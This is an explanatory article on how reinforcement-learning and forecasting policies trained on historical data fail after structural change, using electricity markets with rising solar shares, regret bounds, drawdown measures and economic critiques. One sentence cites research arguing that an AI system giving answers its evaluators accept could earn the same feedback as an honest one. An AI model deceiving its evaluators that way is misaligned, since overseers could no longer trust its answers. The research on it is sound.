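# How policies trained on historical data fail when the environment changes structurally, as when the share of renewables rises

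## Learned policies, structural change and how loss is measured

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to recorded data or to a simulation, that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Researchers and companies build such rules to trade shares, charge and discharge batteries, bid power plants into markets and heat buildings. A fixed policy is one whose parameters no longer change once it is in use. Because it still reflects the conditions of its training period, it can fail after a structural change, meaning a lasting change in how the environment works. The leading example is electricity, where price records only a few years old can become a poor guide to the present market as the renewable share rises. This share, which many papers call penetration, is the fraction of electricity that comes from renewable sources, here mainly wind and solar.

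A policy for a grid battery might be trained on data from years when demand peaked around noon and solar panels supplied little of it. Midday prices were high in those years, so the policy would learn to charge at night and sell at midday. As solar output grows, it would end up selling when power is most plentiful. In Germany, the lowest day-ahead price of the second quarter of 2025 was −€250.32 per megawatt-hour (MWh), between 1pm and 2pm on Sunday 11 May, and the highest was €288.97, between 8pm and 9pm on 30 June, according to the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A battery owner would have paid about €250 to sell one MWh in that May hour. Batteries in California already buy at midday and sell in the evening, according to the *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) by the market monitor of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and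 its wholesale market.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to earn a high total reward. Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, a review of 167 articles by Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), defines this process by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ.

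The state is what the agent observes before it acts. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (2026) uses a state of 60 numbers each hour for a battery that can deliver 2.5 megawatts (MW) and store 10 megawatt-hours (MWh). Twelve describe the present, including the charge level, the current price, and wind and solar output. The other 48 are forecasts of price and net load for the next 24 hours. The action is one of 21 power levels, from full charging to full discharging in steps of a tenth of full power.

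The reward is a number that scores each step. *SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of test environments for energy systems, includes a battery simulation. Its reward is the price times the energy sold, plus a credit for avoided carbon dioxide, minus a penalty at the end of the day if the battery's charge level differs from where it began. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. For a battery they have two parts. The first is how the charge level responds to charging, which is a matter of physics that the owner knows in advance. The second is how the price moves from noon to evening, which depends on everyone else in the market, so the policy can learn it only from data.

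The discount factor, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 per hour, a euro earned eight hours from now counts as 92 cents. With γ = 0.9 it counts as 43 cents, and a policy trained that way has far less reason to hold energy from noon until the evening. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

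The expected value is an average over the transitions in the historical data the agent trained on, so the policy that optimizes it is the best one for that period.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the estimate for selling at noon is €60, α is 0.1 and each sale loses €10. Ignoring the value of the next state, the estimate drops to €53 after one sale and below zero after nineteen. In a fixed policy, these updates have stopped, so the estimate stays at €60.

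A policy that receives the current price as an input is partly protected. It may have learned not to sell at negative prices, if its training data contained any. Deciding whether to wait until 8pm is harder, because the answer depends on what usually follows a noon like this one. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning* also gives its policy forecasts, which carry forward values from the same hours a day and a week earlier. These forecasts reflect market changes within days, but the policy still responds to them as it learned to in training.

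Developers normally divide the historical record in time order into a training period for fitting the policy, a validation period for choosing between versions and settings, and a test period for a final score. That score depends heavily on where the cuts fall. *From Model Optimality to Market Reality* (Abuzayed, 2025), a study of what wind and solar earn in Germany, gives average German day-ahead prices of €37.67 per MWh in 2019, €30.47 in 2020, €96.85 in 2021 and €235.44 in 2022. A developer who trained on 2019 and tested on 2020 could have honestly reported an excellent score that had no bearing on 2022. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of energy trading, notes that a single policy may meet new price regimes, negative prices, crisis spikes and other market zones after training. It also cites forecasting reviews that advise testing on several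 markets and against strong simple baselines.

### How wind and solar change electricity prices

Wholesale electricity is sold in several rounds. In the day-ahead market, buyers and sellers submit bids for the next day, and an auction sets a price for each period. Forecasts of demand and weather are never exact, so trading continues after the auction. In Germany, firms adjust their positions in intraday markets. In California, the grid operator, CAISO, runs real-time markets that recompute the schedule every 15 minutes and every 5 minutes. The day-ahead calculation covers 24 hours, but the 15-minute one covers at most two hours and the 5-minute one covers 65 minutes. CAISO notes that, because of these shorter horizons, a high price early in the day can lead the software to discharge batteries before the evening peak.

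Within a market, the price follows the merit order, in which the operator calls on plants from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand. The last plant needed sets the price for all. Wind and solar cost almost nothing to run, so they come first, and the remaining plants serve the residual load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. A hypothetical system has 20 gigawatts (GW) of plants that cost €40 per MWh to run, 20 GW at €90 and 20 GW at €150, with a midday demand of 55 GW. With 10 GW of solar output, the residual load is 45 GW and the price is €150. With 20 GW of solar the price drops to €90, and with 40 GW to €40. At 55 GW, solar covers the whole demand and the price is near zero. Because the price falls in steps, a policy fitted to data from between two steps has no information about the next drop.

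Abuzayed gives two reasons why prices go below zero. Some coal and nuclear plants are so costly to stop and restart that their owners pay to keep them running, and at other times wind and solar output alone exceeds demand. Subsidies push prices further below zero, because a plant that receives support for each MWh can profit even when it sells at a loss.

Germany had 301 hours of negative day-ahead prices in 2023 and 457 in 2024, as pv magazine reported in *Germany records 457 hours of negative electricity prices in 2024* (2025). The count rose to 573 in 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026). Solar generation grew by 17.3% that year, but the renewable share rose only from 58.5% to 58.8% because hydropower and onshore wind produced less. The annual share is a crude measure of change for a battery, because the hours in which the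 new power arrives matter more.

Solar power has made demand easier to meet at midday but harder to meet in the evening. When the sun sets, other plants must replace solar output within a few hours, a steep increase called a ramp. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026) reports that during a heatwave from 18 to 30 June 2026, German power averaged €88.16 per MWh for delivery between 8am and 8pm and €174.32 for the other twelve hours. Solar panels met the demand for cooling by day, but the residual load climbed at sunset, on some days to more than 50 GW. Many conventional plants cannot earn enough at midday in summer to stay on, so they start up only for the evening, and their operators recover the cost of starting and stopping in those few hours.

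The link between more solar and more negative prices is also specific to one period, and storage can undo it. California's battery fleet grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW at the end of 2024, and these batteries buy and sell at much the same times. Negative prices became roughly 20% rarer there in 2025 even though renewable generation kept growing, according to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Between March 2025 and March 2026, the average midday price rose from −$5.32 to $0.95 per MWh and the evening price fell from $46.43 to $33.32, according to Modo Energy (2026), an industry analyst. The gap between the two shrank from about $52 to $32. A policy that had correctly learned to buy at noon and sell after dark would still have overestimated its margin.

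### Kinds of change

An unusual price does not necessarily mean the market has changed. Three situations can look alike for weeks or months but require different responses.

Random variation is the ordinary fluctuation of an unchanged environment, such as a cloudy day or a power station that shuts down unexpectedly. A policy should cope with it. A regime is a period in which the environment behaves in roughly one way. Many regimes recur, such as periods of little wind or sun in Germany (*dunkelflaute*) and periods of expensive fuel in every market. If the training data contain several examples of a regime, a policy can learn what to do when it returns. A structural change brings lasting conditions that the training data lack. These conditions are called out-of-distribution, a term that also covers conditions that are very rare in the data.

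German data show how hard it is to tell a temporary swing from a lasting trend. The number of hours with prices above €100 seems to swing, falling from 4,106 in 2023 to 2,296 in 2024 and rising to 3,494 in 2025. Hours with negative prices increased in each of those years, which looks like a trend. According to the data site Open Energy Tracker, that trend dates from 2015, but the price surge of 2021 and 2022 interrupted it. An analyst in 2022 might reasonably have concluded that it was over. It is now unclear again whether the trend will continue. In the second quarter of 2026, negative prices occurred in 1,006 quarter-hours, down from 1,380 a year earlier, even though Germany had added over 15 GW of solar capacity. Gas was about 25% more expensive and onshore wind output was 12% lower, which may be temporary. But the grid operator Amprion's *Market Report 2026* also describes new arrangements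 for switching off solar plants when prices are negative, and their effect could last. One quarter is too short to tell how much each of these contributed to the fall.

Structural change can affect different parts of the decision problem. In the simplest case, only the inputs change, so some states become more common while everything else works as before. Suppose sunny noons with a residual load of 15 GW were rare in training and are now frequent, but still lead to the same prices. What the policy learned about them is still correct, but it is based on few examples.

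A change in the transitions does more damage, because the same state now leads to a different result and old examples of it are misleading. The German evenings of June 2026 were close to such a case. Residual load passed 50 GW, and the price for one quarter-hour was €747.10. Prices were lower in November 2025, even though residual load reached about 64 GW, because more conventional plants were available. Operators do much of their maintenance in summer. If a policy's inputs include load, wind and sun but not plant availability, the link between residual load and price would seem to have changed. Whether a change counts as a change in inputs or in transitions therefore depends partly on what the designer included in the state.

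Finally, what an action earns can change. If a government stopped paying a subsidy in hours with negative prices, producing in those hours would lose money even if the weather, the plant and the market price were the same as before. Changes to market rules can have a similar effect. The German day-ahead auctions moved from hourly to 15-minute products on 1 October 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, *15-minute wholesale prices available*), so a policy that acts once an hour now faces four prices within each step.

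Test environments usually cover only part of this range. Yeh and colleagues change the transitions but keep the states, actions and reward function fixed. Their shifts include changes in electric-car drivers' habits when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and changes in grid emissions as power plants open and close. A falling midday price also fits this scheme, because revenue is still calculated as price times quantity, with a lower price.

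### Measuring the loss

Total profit over a test period shows whether a policy earned money, but not how bad its worst stretch was. This matters because an owner with limited cash may have to stop during that stretch. Two measures from finance quantify how bad such stretches are.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak in accumulated value to a later low, usually as a percentage of the peak. The Sharpe ratio is the average return, usually minus a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. For example, an account that starts at 100 and has monthly returns of +8%, +8%, −8%, −8% and +10% goes to 108.0, 116.6, 107.3, 98.7 and 108.6. Its maximum drawdown is the fall from 116.6 to 98.7, or 15.4%. The average return is 2% and the standard deviation is 9.2%, so with a risk-free rate of zero the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.22.

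If the same five returns come in a different order (+8%, −8%, +8%, −8%, +10%), the account again ends at 108.6 and the Sharpe ratio is still 0.22, but the maximum drawdown is only 8.6%. The Sharpe ratio does not depend on the order of returns, which matters for fixed policies because a structural change tends to bunch losses together as the same mistake recurs day after day. This bunching also undermines the common practice of multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by the square root of twelve to annualize it, which assumes that one month's return is unrelated to the next.

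Percentage drawdown is harder to interpret for a battery or power plant than for a fund, whose capital provides a natural base. A battery's accumulated profit starts at zero. If it rises to €10,000 and then falls to −€5,000, the drawdown is 150% of the peak, but the same €15,000 loss after a peak of €100,000 would be 15%. A percentage drawdown for such an asset therefore means little without a stated base and start date.

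## What past data cannot tell a policy about a new regime

When a policy fails after a structural change, a better training method often would not have helped, because the training data fitted several possible futures equally well and no single policy suited all of them.

### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose a battery owner must decide each noon whether to buy power and sell it that evening. Two scenarios are identical until the training period ends. In the first, evening prices then stay high, and the trade earns €10 per MWh. In the second, competitors install batteries that also sell in the evening, and the trade loses €10 per MWh after energy losses and wear. Not trading earns nothing in either scenario. The policy receives the same inputs at noon in both.

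The dataset is the same in both worlds, so any training method produces the same policy in both, or the same odds of each policy if it uses random numbers. The battery therefore acts with the same probability p in both worlds. Regret is the gap between the best available payoff and the payoff the policy earns. Its average is 10 − 10p in the first world and 10p in the second. These add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and no training method can guarantee an average regret below 5. A policy that always acts or always holds risks a regret of 10.

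Tossing a coin to decide whether to use the battery gives an expected regret of €5 in either world. Using half the battery also gives a regret of €5, because it earns €5 instead of €10 in the first world and loses €5 instead of nothing in the second. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives a general formula for such splits, in which the share committed to an action grows with what the owner could miss by not taking it. If acting could earn €30 or lose €10, the owner would commit three-quarters of the battery, and the regret would be €7.50 in either world.

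More data of the same kind would not help. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, distinguishes statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. Ten more years of prices from before the new batteries arrived would make the owner surer only of the old evening price, not the new one. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even an RL agent with unlimited data and computing power would learn only how to solve its training task.

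This limits what anyone can guarantee, but it does not imply a loss. An owner who has good reason to think the first world is 90% likely should act, for an expected gain of €8. But the 90% has to come from outside the training data, perhaps from a register of planned battery projects. The owner could also add the number of installed batteries to the policy's inputs, so that the inputs at noon differ between the two worlds. But if that number barely changed during training, the policy would have almost no examples of how prices respond to it.

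Records can leave such gaps even when the environment stays the same, because they cover only the actions that someone took. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves a limit on learning from fixed datasets by constructing a family of artificial environments. In one state the recorded agent always took the same action, and some of the environments differ only in which of two untried actions earns a reward there. Their records look the same, so a learner that cannot run its own policy cannot tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that feedback on an AI system's behaviour cannot guarantee that it is honest, since a system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can earn the same feedback as an honest one.

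The owner of a small battery can use past prices to calculate what any untried schedule would have earned, because the battery's trades hardly move the market. This calculation is harder for the owner of a large power plant, because a different bid might have changed the price.

### How much value a change can cost

The two worlds gave opposite results for the same action. Many real changes are smaller than that, and a standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how much they can reduce a fixed policy's expected return. It measures the change in transitions by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new environments assign to any set of next states. With ε = 0.01, at most one transition in a hundred leads somewhere it would not have led before.

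If every reward lies between 0 and R, the total discounted reward lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A diverted transition can therefore cost at most R/(1 − γ), starting one step later. Since at most a share ε of transitions goes astray, the expected cost per step is at most γεR/(1 − γ). Adding this up over all future steps, with discounting, divides it by 1 − γ once more. The value of a fixed policy thus moves by at most

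γεR / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, this allows a loss of 99 on a scale of 100. Changes in the rewards can increase the loss further. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states a version in which a change of up to 0.1 in each reward would add as much as 10.

A loss of 99 from a change in one transition out of a hundred sounds implausible, and it is in fact impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof lets another 1% of the probability go astray at every step, until more than 100% has done so. For R = 1 and unchanged rewards, their exact limit is

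1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which comes to 49.7 in this example. They also constructed a case that reaches it. An agent starts in a state that pays 1 at every step forever, which is worth 100. After the change, each step carries a 1% chance of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. The agent's prospects are then worth only 50.3.

The same 1% would do almost no harm if the agent could leave the bad state after one step, because the agent's expected return would still be 99.0. Both cases have the same ε, so the bound allows for a large loss but does not show that one will occur. The bound also does not account for which states the policy visits. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the loss as a sum of one-step errors along the path the policy follows in the true environment, so a change in states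 the policy never reaches adds nothing to the loss.

A policy that gives more weight to the future is more exposed. With γ = 0.9, Lobel and Parr's limit is about 8% of the scale (0.83 out of 10), compared with nearly 50% at γ = 0.99. A battery's developer cannot simply choose a low γ, because the policy has to plan from noon to evening.

Total variation distance is also a poor measure of change in electricity prices. It could be as large as 1 whether every price fell by one cent or by €100, because in either case the old and new prices might never coincide. The classical bound would then allow a loss of 9,900 on a scale of 100 even for the one-cent fall, which the owner would hardly notice.

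A policy can lose value after a change without incurring any regret. The agent in Lobel and Parr's trap can do nothing to avoid falling, so the best policy loses just as much and the regret is zero. They show that, in general, a policy that was optimal before the change falls short of the new optimum by at most twice the limit on value.

### Two older arguments from economics

Economists had the same problem with the models that governments used to compare taxes and other measures. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these models could not show what a new government policy would do, even if they had forecast well for years. Their equations described how households and firms had behaved in the past. But people take the rules they expect into account, so new rules change their behaviour, and the old equations stop fitting.

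One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit. The usual estimates assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end next year has a stronger reason to invest now. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise firms' desired capital about seven times as much as the usual method implied. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts about one year, the factor was 4.5.

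Keynesian economists disputed how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s this argument could explain. The mechanism is easy to see in electricity markets, where past prices reflect how owners bid under the rules of the time. If a government stops subsidising wind farms in hours with negative prices, their owners lose their reason to bid below zero, and a policy trained on the old records will act as if low prices were as common as before. Competitors also respond to prices, as battery owners in California did. Weather and battery chemistry do not depend on anyone's expectations, so the critique applies to only part of what a battery policy learns.

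Lucas explained why relations break down. Michael Clements and David Hendry studied which breakdowns harm forecasts most. Their *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008) defines forecast failure as accuracy significantly worse than a model's fit to the past would suggest, and concludes that its main cause is a shift in the mean of a variable.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows how a shift in the mean biases forecasts. Applied to electricity, its model might describe a price as a mean of €40, plus the effects of several variables measured as deviations from their averages, plus noise. Leaving out a variable, or a change in the strength of its effect, makes forecasts less precise but does not bias them, because the variable's deviations average to zero. But if the mean price falls to €10, forecasts will be €30 too high on average until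 someone updates the model, even if it described the past perfectly.

Clements and Hendry simulated two variables, each of which depended on the previous values of both. They first changed all the intercepts and feedback parameters by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors, but kept the long-run means the same. On a graph, the result looked almost identical to the original. They then shifted the means by just three standard deviations, and the break was obvious.

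Clements and Hendry's real example is a model of M1, a measure of Britain's money supply that includes current accounts. Its equation had been stable for almost a decade when interest-paying accounts arrived in 1984 and made holding money more attractive. The model then forecast falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes between mid-1985 and mid-1989 lay outside the 95% forecast intervals. The model left out the interest rate on M1 itself, which had been zero until 1984, so the earlier records would have been the same whether or not that rate mattered. Clements and Hendry therefore state that no test on past data can reveal a later failure of this kind.

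Later work made the distinction between means and other parameters less sharp, because a change in another parameter can also shift the mean. If each value in a series is 10 plus half the previous value, the long-run mean is 20. If the fraction rises from half to three-quarters, the mean rises to 40. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) show in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* that these indirect shifts can also cause forecast failure, and that detecting a shift does not by itself repair the forecasts.

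A biased forecast can still lead to a good decision. If all prices fell by €30, the best schedule for a battery would hardly change, because the battery profits from price differences between hours. The average difference therefore matters more to its owner than the average price, but it can shift too, as it did in California.

### Guarantees for agents that keep learning

An agent that keeps learning can recover from a wrong guess about which world it is in, because after some weeks of low evening prices its data no longer fit the first world. Theorists measure its performance by dynamic regret, the total gap between its rewards and those of the best policy at each moment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) explains that a single fixed policy is an inappropriate benchmark here because the best policy may change over time. Another type of guarantee,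 relevant to combining policies, compares the agent with the best policy in a given set.

The guarantees also depend on how much the environment changes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a variation budget as the sum of the distances between the environments in consecutive episodes. With T rounds and a budget of B, good algorithms keep dynamic regret to the order of B^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Average regret per round is then about (B/T)^(1/3). With B = 1, this is 0.1 after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million. But if B grows as fast as T, the average does not fall. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) guarantees a falling average only when total variation grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

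*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) describes an algorithm that achieves a near-optimal regret rate by restarting its learning at intervals, which discards outdated experience. This version must be given the variation budget in advance. A second version adapts to an unknown budget, and its average regret still tends to zero.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves this for a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the reward for that choice. The proof divides time into blocks of H rounds and sets new rewards at the start of each block. The agent must find the best option again in every block, which adds regret of order √H each time, so its total regret over T rounds is of order T/√H. Shorter blocks increase total regret, but they use up the variation budget faster because the rewards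 change more often. The shortest blocks that the budget allows give the B^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the argument to Markov decision processes, again with a series of abrupt changes.

An agent loses some reward by checking whether anything has changed. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that even when rewards contain little noise, an agent must keep testing options it has rejected, in case one of them has improved. An agent that gives up very little reward for these tests in stable periods will lose more when an option does improve. The owner of a small battery loses less by checking, because market prices are public whether or not the battery trades.

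None of these guarantees covers a fixed policy. If a single lasting change costs it €5 a day, the total loss is €1,825 after one year and €18,250 after ten. A suitable learning agent's average regret keeps falling, because the variation budget does not grow after that one change. Even for such an agent, the guarantees apply to total regret over long periods, and the bounds grow with the number of states and actions. An owner with little cash could go bankrupt before the agent has adapted.

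### Assumptions that make generalisation possible

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes generalizing to a new distribution as impossible without assumptions about the task. A useful assumption must be weak enough to be roughly true in practice and strong enough to let an algorithm do better when it is true.

A developer can start with physical facts that do not depend on the renewable share, such as how charging changes a battery's energy level and when the sun will set. Lucas, too, expected parameters that reflect technology and tastes to be fairly stable. Such knowledge can fill gaps in the data. In the hypothetical merit-order market, a developer who knows the plants' costs can calculate the next drop in price even if the training data do not include it. That calculation still assumes that owners bid their costs and that no new batteries add to midday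 demand.

A developer may also assume that some causal relation stays the same. A policy that relies on prices being high at noon will fail as solar power grows, while one that relies on residual load, which made those prices high, has a better chance. But a stable relation may not be enough if the new values lie outside the training range. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that in linear classification, which separates groups with a straight boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success unless the stable inputs cover the same range in training and in new environments. Many boundaries can separate the training cases equally well but classify new ones differently. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows that a model can still succeed outside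 the range in some cases, provided it uses only the stable inputs.

Manski notes that a different kind of data can replace some assumptions. For example, a developer could use records from a market that already has a higher renewable share, but would then have to assume that the two markets respond in similar ways.

Finally, a developer can assume a limit on how large the change will be. If acting at noon could lose at most €2 in the second world instead of €10, a battery that acted with a probability of five-sixths would have a regret of at most €1.67 in either world. A variation budget sets such a limit, and so does the set of conditions in methods that optimise a policy for the worst case. The guarantee no longer holds if the change exceeds the limit. The average German price in 2022 was more than six times the 2019 average, so a developer who in 2020 had allowed for prices to triple,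 which might have seemed cautious, would have set the limit too low.

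## How one fixed policy turns a change into a large drawdown

A battery owner runs a fixed policy that buys 1 MWh every night and sells 0.9 MWh at midday, after energy losses. During training, power cost €30 at night and €60 at midday, so each cycle earned 0.9 × 60 − 30 = €24. Then solar power grows, the midday price drops to €20 and the night price rises to €50. The same cycle now loses 50 − 0.9 × 20 = €32. If the policy runs for 100 days at the old prices and 45 days at the new ones, accumulated profit climbs to €2,400 and then falls by €1,440 to €960, a drawdown of 60%. After 75 days at the new prices, the entire profit would be gone.

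The new market is no harder to trade in than the old one. Buying at midday and selling at night would earn 0.9 × 50 − 20 = €25 a day, slightly more than the old cycle did. The policy's regret is therefore €57 a day, all of it from trading in the wrong direction.

### The same loss every day

Random daily gains and losses partly cancel out. If a coin toss decided each day whether the battery gained or lost €32, the total after 45 days would be within about €215 of zero roughly two-thirds of the time. The fixed policy loses €1,440 over the same period because no good days offset the bad ones.

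*On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) shows that, over long periods, the expected maximum drawdown of a random path with a steady trend grows with the logarithm of time if the trend is upward, with the square root of time if it is zero, and in proportion to time if it is downward. Quadrupling the period therefore doubles the expected maximum drawdown of a trader who breaks even on average and quadruples it for one who loses on average.

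None of these losses changes the parameters of a fixed policy. Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, describe the same problem in share trading, where a single policy can keep exploiting relationships that no longer exist. The choice of inputs can make this worse. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent given the hour of the day may learn that a certain hour is expensive and keep treating it as expensive after the daily pattern has changed. An input that compares the recent price in that hour with prices in other hours would at least reflect the change.

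### No sign of doubt

Many policies are neural networks, which produce an output for any input, however far it is from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies a common type of network that computes its scores in straight-line pieces. Far enough out in any direction, only one piece applies, so each option's score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the others usually keeps growing, and the network's confidence in the highest-scoring option approaches 100%. The networks in the paper sorted inputs into categories, but a policy that scores charging, holding and selling in the same way could behave similarly.

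Other networks make less extreme predictions as inputs move away from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that these predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. This would not protect the battery owner, because a network that predicts the profit from buying at night would drift towards the training average of €24, and the policy would still buy.

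Some RL agents predict a whole distribution of returns, and a wide distribution could serve as a warning. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested such agents on three simple video games by restarting each game from the same position thousands of times. The test focused on positions where the predictions implied the largest difference in risk between the agent's two best actions. Across three algorithms, the restarts refuted 40% to 95% of these differences. In a control game with gambles of known size, the same test confirmed at least 96% of the real differences, so it could detect them where they existed.

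The games had not changed since training, so a new regime did not cause these errors. Even a perfect prediction of the training distribution would not help the battery owner, because the battery earned €24 on every training day and that distribution therefore has no spread.

### Rare losses that barely affect the average

Including a few of the new days in the training data may not be enough. Suppose one training day in a hundred had the new prices. A policy that always runs the old cycle would average 0.99 × 24 − 0.01 × 32 = €23.44 a day. A policy that reverses the cycle on those days would average €24.01. The difference is 57 cents, or 2.4%, so a training run that ends within 3% of the best average could produce either policy. Once every day has the new prices, the difference is €57 a day.

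Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. When mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare, going to the corner earns almost as much on average as going to the cheese. A policy counts as acceptable if its average reward in training is within a set tolerance of the best possible. If the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than that tolerance, some acceptable policy goes to the corner and fails when the cheese moves. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, but in their experiments the standard method, which maximises average reward over randomly drawn mazes, also produced such policies.

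An average also does not depend on the order of gains and losses. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) warns that an agent whose reward leaves out drawdown can learn a policy that looks profitable on average but is unattractive to trade with. One response is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the current drawdown, as *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) does, so that a drawdown twice as deep is penalized four times as much. This would not change the battery policy learned from the original training data, because every day in that data was profitable and the drawdown and penalty would always be zero.

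### Actions that lead to unfamiliar states

A policy's own actions can also lead it into states that were absent from its training. Suppose the battery policy has learned to sell only when the midday price is above €40. After the change, it buys energy for €50 at night, but the midday price is €20, so it doesn't sell. The next night begins with a full battery, whereas every night in training began with an empty one. Selling immediately would recover €45, but the policy could just as easily hold the energy for weeks.

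Researchers who study agents that imitate an expert call such chains compounding errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake, an agent may encounter situations absent from the expert's demonstrations, which leads to further mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs difficult control problems in which a lower bound on the resulting cost grows by a factor of 17/16 with each extra step, doubling about every eleven steps, up to a cap.

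An RL agent is less exposed to growing errors because its training includes recovering from its own mistakes, though only under the conditions of the training period. Errors also have less room to grow in storage control than in tasks such as moving a robot arm. The simulated reservoir in *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* can reach only 17 water levels, and a series of mistakes ends when the reservoir is full or empty. But a familiar level can still occur at an unfamiliar hour or price.

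### Position size and the base of the percentage

Larger trades multiply the loss in euros, but their effect on the percentage drawdown depends on what the loss is measured against. The table compares four versions of the example, measuring the drawdown first against accumulated profit alone and then against accumulated profit plus €10,000 of starting capital.

| Trading | Loss from peak | Drawdown, profit only | Drawdown, with €10,000 of capital |
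|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | €1,440 | 60% | 11.6% |
| Half size | €720 | 60% | 6.4% |
| Ten times the size | €14,400 | 60% | 42.4% |
| Full size, stopping after ten bad days | €320 | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Halving every trade halves both the peak and the loss, so their ratio stays at 60%. If the peak includes the €10,000 of capital, smaller trades reduce the percentage because the capital stays the same. For an owner worried about running out of cash, the second measure or the loss in euros is more useful.

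The percentage also depends on the start date, since after only 50 good days the same loss would have been 120% of the peak. *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017) avoids this problem by defining the depth of a drawdown as peak profit minus current profit, which is €1,440 in either case. *MARS-DA* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports maximum drawdowns above 55% for several strategies in a back-test of electricity bidding but does not state the starting capital.

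Changing the trade size along the way does affect the profit-only percentage. An owner who, encouraged by 100 good days, doubles the trade size just before the prices change would lose €2,880 after a peak of €2,400, a drawdown of 120%. *MOIRA* (2026) compared two sizing rules for AI agents that trade pairs of shares, and one rule gave the deeper maximum drawdown in 11 of 13 configurations.

Stopping after ten bad days works on either measure because it limits how often the error repeats, and it saves €1,120 in the example. But if the bad days were temporary, each good day missed afterwards would cost €24, so a false alarm that idled the battery for 47 good days would cost about as much as stopping saves here. The value of stopping therefore depends on how reliable the alarm is.

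### Many owners with similar policies

Spreading money over several batteries offers little protection if they all run the same policy. If 100 owners each gained or lost €32 a day, independently and at random, their combined result would typically be within €320 of zero. If they all run the old cycle at the new prices, they lose a combined €3,200 every day. A lender to all 100 would face missed payments from many of them at the same time.

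The owners can also cause the change themselves. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *PowerMarketJax*, simulated a local market for 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries. They put increasing numbers of households on a fixed schedule, charging from 11am to 3pm and discharging from 6pm to 10pm, while the rest left their batteries idle. A single household on the schedule gained €1.13 a day. Households on the schedule began to lose money once 210 to 240 took part, and with all 1,200 each lost €1.25 a day. Charging together raised the midday price and discharging together lowered the evening price, until the difference no longer covered energy losses and battery wear.

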